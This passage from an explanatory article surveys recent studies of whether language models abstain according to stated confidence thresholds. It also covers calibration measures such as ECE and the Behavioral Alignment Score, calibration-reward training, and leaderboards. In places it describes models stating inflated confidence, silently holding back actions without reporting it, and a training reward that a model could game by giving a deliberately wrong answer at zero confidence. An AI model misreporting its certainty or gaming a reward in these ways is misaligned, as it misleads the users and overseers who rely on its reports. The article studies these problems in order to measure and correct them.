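Moon tried to separate them in much smaller models that anyone can download. The November 2026 study covers 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. They come from four model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3).

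Moon used the same rule as Kalai and colleagues, with and without an extra line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of 500 factual questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

| Prompt | No threshold stated | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

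At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, so the first result alone is not enough to conclude that the models had become careful about errors.

Abstention had little room to rise above 93%, which explains part of this flatness. But with the same line, four other models that Moon tested abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

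Moon calls a model compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right is above the threshold. A tester can't see that probability, but if it does not depend on the threshold, a compliant model must pass two checks:

1. Coverage, the share of questions it answers, must not rise as the threshold rises.
2. It must not decline a question at one threshold and answer the same question at a higher one.

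A model that is 60% sure of an answer can give it at a confidence threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. No fixed probability is consistent with withholding the answer at 0.5 and giving it at 0.9.

Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints failed both checks. Abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, so coverage rose. Across five thresholds, the checkpoints broke the second condition on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one checkpoint broke it on 40%. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold might have changed a model's estimate of its chances, or that some reversals might have been noise.

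With the line, reversals were rare, but a model that declines to answer every question also passes both checks. The released version of OLMo 3 behaved as if it had less than an even chance of being right on 483 of the 500 questions. When it had to answer those 483, it got 32% right. It could have gained points by answering many of them if it could tell which ones it knew.

Small changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, the model abstained 35% of the time with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another. When the prompt gave no threshold and just asked the model to say "I don't know" if it did not know, it abstained 55% of the time.

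Moon also ran a test in which models did not have to estimate their own accuracy. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. A model should give an answer with a 70% chance of being correct if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9. On a scale where following the threshold exactly scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. They scored higher, at 0.18, when the prompt contained no question or answer, so they could apply the rule to some extent in the abstract.

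A larger model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.46 when Moon supplied the probability. But with the "I abstain" line, its abstention rate on ordinary questions rose by only 3.4 points when the threshold increased from 0.5 to 0.9. Evidently, a model that can compare two numbers in a prompt will not necessarily compare its own uncertainty with a threshold.

### Why do other studies find more response, or less?

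In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and first measured each model's confidence when it could not abstain. Low confidence in that first run predicted which questions the model later declined.

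To test whether Gemma's confidence affected how often it abstained, the researchers altered its internal activity while it was reading a question. They added or subtracted a pattern of activity taken from questions on which it had been unusually confident. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came through changes in the probabilities Gemma gave to the options.

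They then stated thresholds from 0% to 100%, and the models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but did not fully follow it. At a stated threshold of 46%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when it was 80% confident, though the rule called for an answer. Moon notes that it also declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. With four options, the most likely one always has at least a 25% chance of being correct, so a model following the rule would never have abstained at that threshold.

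GPT-4o's abstentions also did not greatly improve its accuracy on the questions it still answered. When it was free to abstain and had no stated threshold, it declined 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right, compared with 64% when it answered everything. A model can act on its confidence even when that confidence poorly predicts which answers are right.

The choice of models and prompts also favoured a positive result. Kumaran and colleagues excluded a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because it rarely abstained. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80% with the original prompt, so they tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. That is a reasonable way to study how abstention works in a model, but it shows little about how the model would respond to an untuned instruction.

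Model size explains some of the difference from Moon's results. In three model families that Moon tested, the larger model responded more to a supplied probability. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 points hardly changed how often ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, abstained on questions ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam.

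On that last test, GPT-5-mini gave an average confidence of 67% at penalties of 10 or more. A penalty of 10 implies a threshold of 91%, so the model should have abstained far more often. Its decisions matched its stated confidence only 26% of the time, and telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a stated percentage may differ from whatever estimate a model uses to decide.

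These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues asked whether confidence and the threshold influence abstention, while Wang and colleagues asked whether each decision was the best one given the model's stated confidence. GPT-4o's abstentions could respond to confidence and the threshold without being the best decisions. The models in the Nature experiment also adjusted in the right direction but still lost points. That experiment stated the threshold as a percentage, so the models did not have to work it out from a penalty, but a small check by Kalai and colleagues with penalties gave similar results.

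### Rewards for abstaining

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answers may change with one part of a scoring rule but not with another. Their prompts requested a confidence level and stated separate payoffs for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. If these payoffs are a, −b and g, and p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is better when ap − b(1 − p) > g, which means p must be greater than (b + g)/(a + b). The table applies this formula to four sets of payoffs that they tried with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. They also made the model guess after each abstention to see whether it would have been right.

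| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Implied threshold | Errors among answers given | Right answers not withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 44.5% | 94.2% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 41.8% | 90.0% |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 42.5% | 90.6% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never answer | 28.5% | 67.7% |

Across the first three rows, the model's behaviour should have ranged from answering nearly everything to answering almost nothing, but the results are similar. Only the 40-point reward for abstaining made much difference. Even then, the model gave about two thirds of the right answers it had available, although each earned only 1 point.

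This seems to conflict with Moon's result, because the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' rule is also a reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that offering a reward at all may matter more than its exact size. The increase from 0.4 to 40 is also far larger than the one from 0.5 to 0.9. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) varied the penalty on multiple-choice questions with the right option removed, and according to Moon, the instruction to abstain again mattered more than the size of the penalty.

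The full I-CALM prompt added five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. It led to better choices about which answers to withhold. With it, GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its errors and kept 81% of its right answers. When the prompt merely invited the model to say "I don't know", GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its errors but kept only 47% of its right answers. The same invitation made Llama 3 8B decline 99.8% of questions.

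GPT-5 mini still answered too often under the stated payoffs. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 point, and abstaining earned 0.4. When the model answered, it needed to be right at least 70% of the time, but it was right only 64.5% of the time. It earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.4 it would have earned by always abstaining.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

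If a model does not apply a threshold reliably, a separate program can do it. Moon tested a simple version:

1. The model answers every question, with no option to abstain.
2. In a new conversation, the tester asks whether the answer is correct and reads the probability that the model gives to "True".
3. Using questions with known answers, the tester works out how often answers with a similar score are right, and replaces the score with that frequency.
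4. The program releases the answer only if this recalibrated probability is above the threshold.

Raising the threshold can then only remove answers, so the program passes both of Moon's checks automatically. The table compares the program with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints.

| Threshold | "I abstain" line: questions answered | "I abstain" line: answers right | Outside threshold: questions answered | Outside threshold: answers right |
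|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The program scored clearly higher at 0.5, mainly because it answered many more questions. The difference at 0.75 was too small to distinguish from chance, and at 0.9 neither method scored much higher than it would have by abstaining on every question.

These figures depend on calibrating the program on the same kind of question it will face. When Moon calibrated it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, it answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than always abstaining. A score that meant an 80% chance of being right on trivia may mean a much lower chance on obscure facts. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious, which did less harm. It still beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold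 of 0.5.

Wang and colleagues also used a program to apply the threshold afterwards, based on the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this reduced the losses of all ten models at high penalties. GPT-5-mini improved from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten still scored below zero, because their stated confidence was too high and the program did not correct for this.

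A separate model can also learn to recognise doubtful answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (October 2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-14B to judge whether the original model's answers were correct. They compared this selector with a filter based on the original model's own recalibrated confidence. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector released 30.9% of answers on TriviaQA, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and 14.5% of its released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. Most of the extra answers came at the 0.85 threshold, where the filter released only two out of 2,000.

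On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the selector lost fewer points than the filter but still scored slightly below always abstaining. Some of that shortfall came from the marking program, which required an exact match with a listed answer. A partial human review found 40 right answers that the program had marked wrong, 19 of them on NQ-Open. Correcting these errors raised the selector's average score on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether answering was better than abstaining. The advantage on TriviaQA hardly changed.

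### Training the decision itself

Terven and colleagues also trained the answering model by reinforcement learning, which makes replies that earn higher rewards more likely. They compared a penalty for errors that varied with the stated threshold to a fixed penalty. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage on TriviaQA by about two percentage points with either penalty, so varying the penalty gave no visible extra control over coverage. Differences between training runs were too large for a firm conclusion.

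They point to one possible obstacle. The method compares the rewards of several replies to the same question. If all the replies are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison stays the same. The model gets a signal about the threshold only when some replies are answers and others are abstentions.

Moon trained the released OLMo 3 model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model should answer more questions at lower thresholds, but at a new threshold of 0.3 it answered 17%, compared with 31% at 0.5. Training on four thresholds corrected the order, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made this version answer 93% at 0.75. Many users might make that request without meaning to ask for more guesses.

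### Do stated thresholds matter if users never state one?

Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely give a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use in this respect. A model could follow every threshold in an open rubric and still, in ordinary use, guess a lift's weight limit as readily as a pub quiz answer, because nobody had told it that an error about the lift was more dangerous.

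The objection limits what an open rubric can measure, but the ability to follow a stated penalty is still useful. A hospital could put a threshold in its chatbot's standing instructions, even if no patient ever mentions one. For other uses, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a test could hide its rule and set a penalty to suit each question, which would measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. Agreeing on the penalties would be difficult. A designer could avoid some of that difficulty by putting the same factual question in two settings, such as a quiz and a message from an engineer, and checking whether the model abstains more in the second.

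There is little evidence about current frontier models. The Nature experiment is still the clearest test of frontier models at several stated thresholds, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since. *AgentAbstain* (2026) covered 17 models in July, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it tested whether they refrained from acting when they should, and it stated no penalty. Gemini 4's low error rates on AA-Omniscience were measured under a single fixed instruction, so they do not show whether the models would guess more if the penalty for errors were lower.

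### What should an evaluation report?

Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, how its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers. Reporting how often it abstains requires results at several thresholds, preferably including zero and with more than one wording. Results at a single threshold can mislead. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had the best score of the four frontier models at 0.75 and the worst at 0.9. To see how decisions change, the tester needs to ask the same questions at every threshold and count the reversals. To examine which questions the model answers, the tester can ask for a best guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, and count how many guesses are right. The tester should also report the score for always abstaining, since so many models score below it.

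Evaluators should also report what they counted as an abstention. In Moon's study, without the "I abstain" line, a language model that marked the replies judged about 20% of them to be abstentions, but more than a third of those did not express the abstention in their first sentence. For three of the four families, a program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost no abstentions.

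Some models in *AgentAbstain* held back from an action without saying so, and the way this silence is scored can reverse a ranking of frontier models. On one of the paper's accuracy measures, Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 59.1% to 52.6% when silence counted as a failure, but GPT-5.5 led by 65.5% to 64.1% when it counted as a success.

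## Can an AI system's stated confidence be scored and trained?

If a model states its confidence reliably, the organizations using it can decide when to trust it. A hospital could release only answers with a stated confidence above 90%, while a pub quiz app could release every answer. Both would need a way to obtain the model's confidence and check that it is reliable.

### Obtaining a model's confidence

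The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for a number with the answer, such as "1869, 70%" for the year the Suez Canal opened. Models tend to round these numbers, as people do. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one set of questions, six ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies, compared with 61.1% for five models trained to reason at length.

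Moon's outside program used another method, reading the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. Reading the probability of the answer itself works badly after a long chain of reasoning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this probability was usually far too high, because the model had already reached an answer while reasoning. For example, a model that has written "so the canal opened in 1869" will almost certainly repeat that date, even if its reasoning was weak.

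A tester can also sample several replies to the same question and use the share that agree as the confidence. The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested is the smallest version of this method. Ten replies take ten times as much compute as one, and sampling misses errors that a model makes consistently, such as a wrong date that it repeats in all ten replies.

Hedging words such as "probably" are the most natural way to express doubt and the hardest to score. Michael and colleagues discarded 54 replies such as "maybe" and "I'm not sure" because they had not set a rule for scoring them before collecting the data. One possible rule is to group answers by phrase and count how many in each group are right. If 90% of a model's answers containing "probably" are right, the word means 90% when that model uses it. Readers may still take it to mean 60%, so a tester would also have to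 ask them how they interpret it.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration for language models is expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, accₘ is the fraction of the group's answers that are correct, and confₘ is the group's average confidence. An ECE of 0.1 means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

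A model can get a perfect ECE by always stating its average accuracy, like the forecaster who announced a 36% chance of rain every day. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A states 60% confidence every time. Model B states 90% confidence in 50 answers, of which 48 are right, and 30% in the other 50, of which 12 are right. Model B is underconfident about the first group and overconfident about the second, by six percentage points each.

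| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.06 | Lower |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.11 | Lower |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.88 | Higher |
| AURC | 0.40 | 0.15 | Lower |

Model A has the better ECE, but only Model B helps a user decide which answers to check.

ECE also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% right.

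That nine-point gap depends heavily on how hard the questions were. The models were underconfident on easy science questions and overconfident on hard logic puzzles. To isolate the effect of difficulty, Michael and colleagues had models guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and current age, and state the chance that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability, so the stated chances can be scored immediately.

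When guesses had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. When they had to be within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder. The reasoning models' confidence tracked difficulty much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and real probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models. A model's ECE on one test is therefore a poor guide to its ECE on a test of different difficulty.

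### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC, also called AUC-ROC, is a ranking measure common in health research. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so Model A gets 0.5.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) measures how often a model is wrong when a user accepts its most confident answers first. At each level of coverage, meaning the share of answers accepted, the tester calculates the percentage of accepted answers that are wrong, then averages these error rates over all levels. A user who accepts only the most confident half of Model B's answers gets an error rate of 4%, which rises to 40% as the user accepts the rest.

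If a model's confidence carries no information, its AURC equals its overall error rate, so a tester should compare the two. In a 2026 study, GPT-4o had an AURC of 0.76 and an error rate of 0.79 on the factual questions of SimpleQA, so its confidence hardly helped to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Both measures depend only on how the model's stated confidence ranks its answers. A model that stated 99% confidence in its right answers and 98% in its wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC, but a user who accepted all answers with at least 90% confidence would accept every error.

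### The Behavioral Alignment Score

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), short for Behavioral Alignment Score, derives a score from the decisions that users would make. A user with threshold t accepts an answer if its stated confidence is at least t. An accepted answer earns 1 if it is right and loses t/(1 − t), the usual penalty for that threshold, if it is wrong. A rejected answer earns 0. The score averages these payoffs over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1.

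1. If the answer is right, every user with a threshold up to s gains 1. The average is ∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s.
2. If it is wrong, every user with a threshold up to s loses t/(1 − t). The average is −∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).
3. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s).
4. The slope of this expression is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero when s = p. Stating the true probability therefore gives the best expected score.

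The table applies the score to an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.32 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 0.99 | −3.62 | −0.85 |

Under the BAS, understating confidence by 40 points lowers the expected score by about 0.12, while overstating it by 39 points lowers it by about 1.09. The Brier score weights every confidence threshold equally, but the BAS weights each threshold t by 1/(1 − t), which gives far more weight to users who demand near-certainty. Log loss gives those users similar weight, but it also weights thresholds near zero heavily.

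Unlike the Brier score, the BAS also rewards accuracy. A model whose stated confidence always matched its true chance of being right would score 0.02 if that chance were always 20%, and 0.72 if it were always 92%. Wu and colleagues report that more accurate models tend to score better, but part of that relationship is built into the formula.

### Twelve models on three tests

Wu and colleagues scored twelve models on SimpleQA, on MedQA (multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams) and on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each model stated its confidence with each answer. The models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since replaced most of them.

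| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA BAS | MedQA BAS | AIME BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 52.7% | −0.48 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% | 49.0% | −0.63 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | 58.5% | −0.66 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | 60.8% | −0.86 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Grok-3 | 32.9% | 60.1% | −0.90 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Large | 28.7% | 64.2% | −1.09 | 0.51 | −0.31 |
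| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 68.8% | −1.26 | 0.57 | −1.42 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 70.5% | −1.30 | 0.70 | −5.06 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | 82.6% | −1.63 | 0.47 | −1.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 68.1% | −2.97 | 0.57 | −3.81 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | 84.1% | −3.63 | 0.39 | −6.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 84.2% | −3.86 | 0.48 | −5.01 |

Every model scored below zero on SimpleQA, so users spread across all thresholds would have done better by ignoring the models' answers. Their calibration errors on the benchmark ranged from 49% to 84%.

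Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy, ECE and AURC on SimpleQA, but Llama's BAS was much worse because more of its wrong answers had stated confidence close to 100%. A wrong answer at exactly 100% would score minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues capped confidence at 99.99%, which limits the loss to about 8.2. A cap of 99.9999% would have raised that limit to about 12.8. The lowest scores in the table therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of cap, and a tester comparing overconfident models should try more than one.

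The high scores on MedQA should also be compared with a baseline, the score each model would have got by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. GPT-4o got 91.3% of the questions right and scored 0.70, the same as its baseline. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.76 against a baseline of 0.72, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Phi-4 scored 0.39, below its baseline of 0.49.

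The way a tester asks for confidence can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, Grok-3 Mini scored −0.86 and Llama 3.3 scored −2.97 when asked directly. When the prompt asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, Llama moved ahead, with −0.25 to Grok-3 Mini's −0.50, though accuracy hardly changed. Having to name alternatives probably makes it harder for a model to put all its confidence in one answer. Asking for confidence in a separate second step gave mixed results.

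Wu and colleagues also recalibrated the models, using answers to 1,000 other SimpleQA questions to replace each stated confidence with a more realistic one. Llama's ECE fell from 68.1% to 1.5%, but its BAS rose only to 0.024, slightly above the 0.020 it would have scored by stating its average accuracy, 19.4%, as its confidence in every answer. Its recalibrated confidence no longer misled users, but it gave them little help in choosing among Llama's answers.

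### Rewarding honest confidence in training

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stated confidence does not affect the reward, so this training does not penalize unwarranted certainty.

Damani and colleagues used this reward to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages. The model answered 63.0% of the questions correctly. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as its error rate, as they would be if it claimed 100% confidence every time. Its AUROC was 0.50.

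Their alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty. If q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

y − (q − y)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is:

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]
= p² − (q − p)²

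The second term is zero when the model states its true confidence, which leaves p². Since p² rises with p, an honest model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

A Brier penalty alone would not have this property. A model could give an answer certain to be wrong, such as "banana" when asked for a date, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect score. Adding the correctness reward removes this incentive when the penalty is a Brier score, but not when it is log loss. The table shows the expected rewards for an honest model.

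| Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | Correctness with Brier penalty (RLCR) | Correctness with log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With log loss, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn a higher expected reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer, such as "banana", with 0% confidence. Giving correctness more weight shrinks this range but never removes it, because the expected reward under log loss always falls at first as the chance of being right rises from zero. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper score avoids the problem if correctness carries enough weight.

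### Results inside and outside the training domain

The table compares versions of the same model after training on HotpotQA. The classifier is a second model that learned to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
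| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while reducing accuracy by less than one point. Most of that improvement could have come from lowering confidence on every answer. A model that always stated 62.1% would have had a Brier score of 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR and 0.37 for the right-or-wrong reward. But RLCR also raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model had become somewhat better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

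The training data probably made this easier. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model could often detect that information was missing. A factual question without accompanying passages gives no such warning. On the other six sets, which included SimpleQA and school mathematics, RLCR still halved the calibration error from the right-or-wrong reward, but the average gap of 21 points is too large for a hospital that wants to release answers with stated confidence above 90%.

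Training on mathematics problems gave similar results. RLCR matched the accuracy of the right-or-wrong reward (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier did as well on ECE and was better at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Outside mathematics, RLCR cut ECE from 0.49 to 0.25, but accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.9%.

The reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even without that analysis.

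The RLCR paper also includes a check that needs no answer key. If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidence in all its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar questions, where the model still gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

### Training for every threshold

In December 2025, researchers at ByteDance and two universities released a method that arrives at the same reward from a different starting point (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*). They wanted a model that would adapt to any threshold a user chose, so they first stated a random threshold in each training prompt and applied the matching penalty. The model's refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, much as other models have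 failed to adjust to stated penalties. It also refused some questions at a threshold of zero, where it should have answered every one.

They then removed the threshold from the prompt and trained the model to state its confidence instead. For each threshold t, they rescaled the payoffs to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention, which keeps t as the break-even point. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer at confidence q earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q², the same rewards as in RLCR. This reward differs from the BAS because it caps the loss from an error at 1, while the BAS puts no limit on a cautious user's losses.

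They used this approach to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with only 4 billion parameters, on mathematics. Their main measure is the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over thresholds and compared with the ratio when the model answers everything. On a hard set of mathematics problems, the logarithm of the improvement was 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If these are natural logarithms, the ratio rose by a factor of about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5.

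This doesn't mean the small model is better at math, since the score compares each model with its own starting point. The small model was also tested on the subject it had been trained on. Its result on SimpleQA is more surprising, because it had no training on factual questions. Its calibration error was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it got far fewer answers right. A model's ability to judge whether it is right seems to be partly separate from its factual knowledge.

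Wu, Liu and colleagues also had models highlight doubtful steps within a solution instead of withholding all of it. The gains were much smaller, 0.183 for their model and 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their training used only the final outcome, so the model got no direct feedback on which steps were wrong.

### What leaderboards reward

Two well-known public leaderboards now report more than accuracy. One of them, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong answers but does not ask models how confident they are. Shortly after its launch in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the best net score (right answers minus wrong ones), at 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 67, even though Artificial Analysis had since removed easier questions.

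A penalty of 1 is mild. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, got 79% of the questions right, so its net score of 67 means that it got about 12% wrong, more than half of those it did not get right. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would score about −29, worse than abstaining on every question. The two Gemini 4 models with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, would score above zero at that penalty with an accuracy of only 27%. The net score is therefore a poor way to choose a model for a user who needs answers to be 90% reliable.

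*Humanity's Last Exam* requires every model to state its confidence but ranks models by accuracy. Scale Labs' leaderboard shows a calibration error beside most scores. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

| Place | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% | 39 |
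| 2 | 46.5% | 20 |
| 3 | 46.4% | 51 |

The second and third entries are nearly tied on accuracy, but the third's calibration error is two and a half times the second's. A Brier score would reflect both accuracy and calibration in one number, and the organisers already collect the data needed to calculate it.

Calibration has improved since the test appeared in early 2025, when models typically had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80. Scale, which helped create the test, reported that OpenAI's o1 had an average stated confidence of 93% and answered 8% of questions correctly, while the later o3 had an average stated confidence of 55% and answered 20% correctly.

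However, the way the organisers chose questions exaggerates overconfidence. They considered a question only if several leading models had failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions at 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. If a test keeps only those 100, the model will look overconfident, with 90% confidence and 0% accuracy. The effect is weaker for newer models that weren't used to select the questions, but they may share some of the older models' mistakes.

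### Does average calibration help with a single answer?

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about drugs, states 80% confidence in each answer, and gets 80 right. It answers 72 of the 80 questions about common drugs correctly (90%), but only 8 of the 20 about rare drugs (40%). The model is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but a doctor who asks about a rare drug would be wrong to rely on the stated 80%.

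A tester can measure calibration separately for groups such as common and rare drugs, or children and adults. Each division leaves fewer questions per group, and no list of groups will cover every way patients differ. Still, a few obvious divisions would catch the worst cases. GPT-4o had an ECE of 3.5% on MedQA and 73.8% on the AIME, so an average over both would have misrepresented its calibration on each.

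The life-table test avoids this difficulty because it compares the confidence in each reply with a known probability for people of that age and sex. The same comparison can be made wherever researchers have measured frequencies, as with the side effects of a common drug, but not for most factual questions, where the answer is either right or wrong.

### Do users act on stated confidence?

The BAS assumes that people accept an answer exactly when its stated confidence reaches their threshold, but real users may not look at the number. Michael and colleagues cite evidence that many people rely on language models heavily and without question, but tested only the models, not users.

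Researchers could test whether doctors act on stated confidence by giving them the same answers with accurate percentages, inflated percentages or none, and counting how often they looked up the answers that were wrong. If doctors checked answers marked 60% no more often than answers marked 95%, better calibration would not protect their patients.

An outside program like Moon's would at least apply the threshold every time. It can recalibrate the confidence scores, so it depends mainly on correct answers getting higher scores than wrong ones. A patient reading a single reply has no record to use to correct the score, so the patient depends on the score itself being right.

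## What do pass-or-fail scores say about long, open-ended work?

A marker can check the year the Suez Canal opened in seconds. Repairing a program, writing a report or designing a ring for a customer takes hours and can go wrong in many ways, so the tester first has to decide what counts as a pass. Testers mark this kind of work in four main ways:

- Automatic tests run a program and check whether it behaves correctly.
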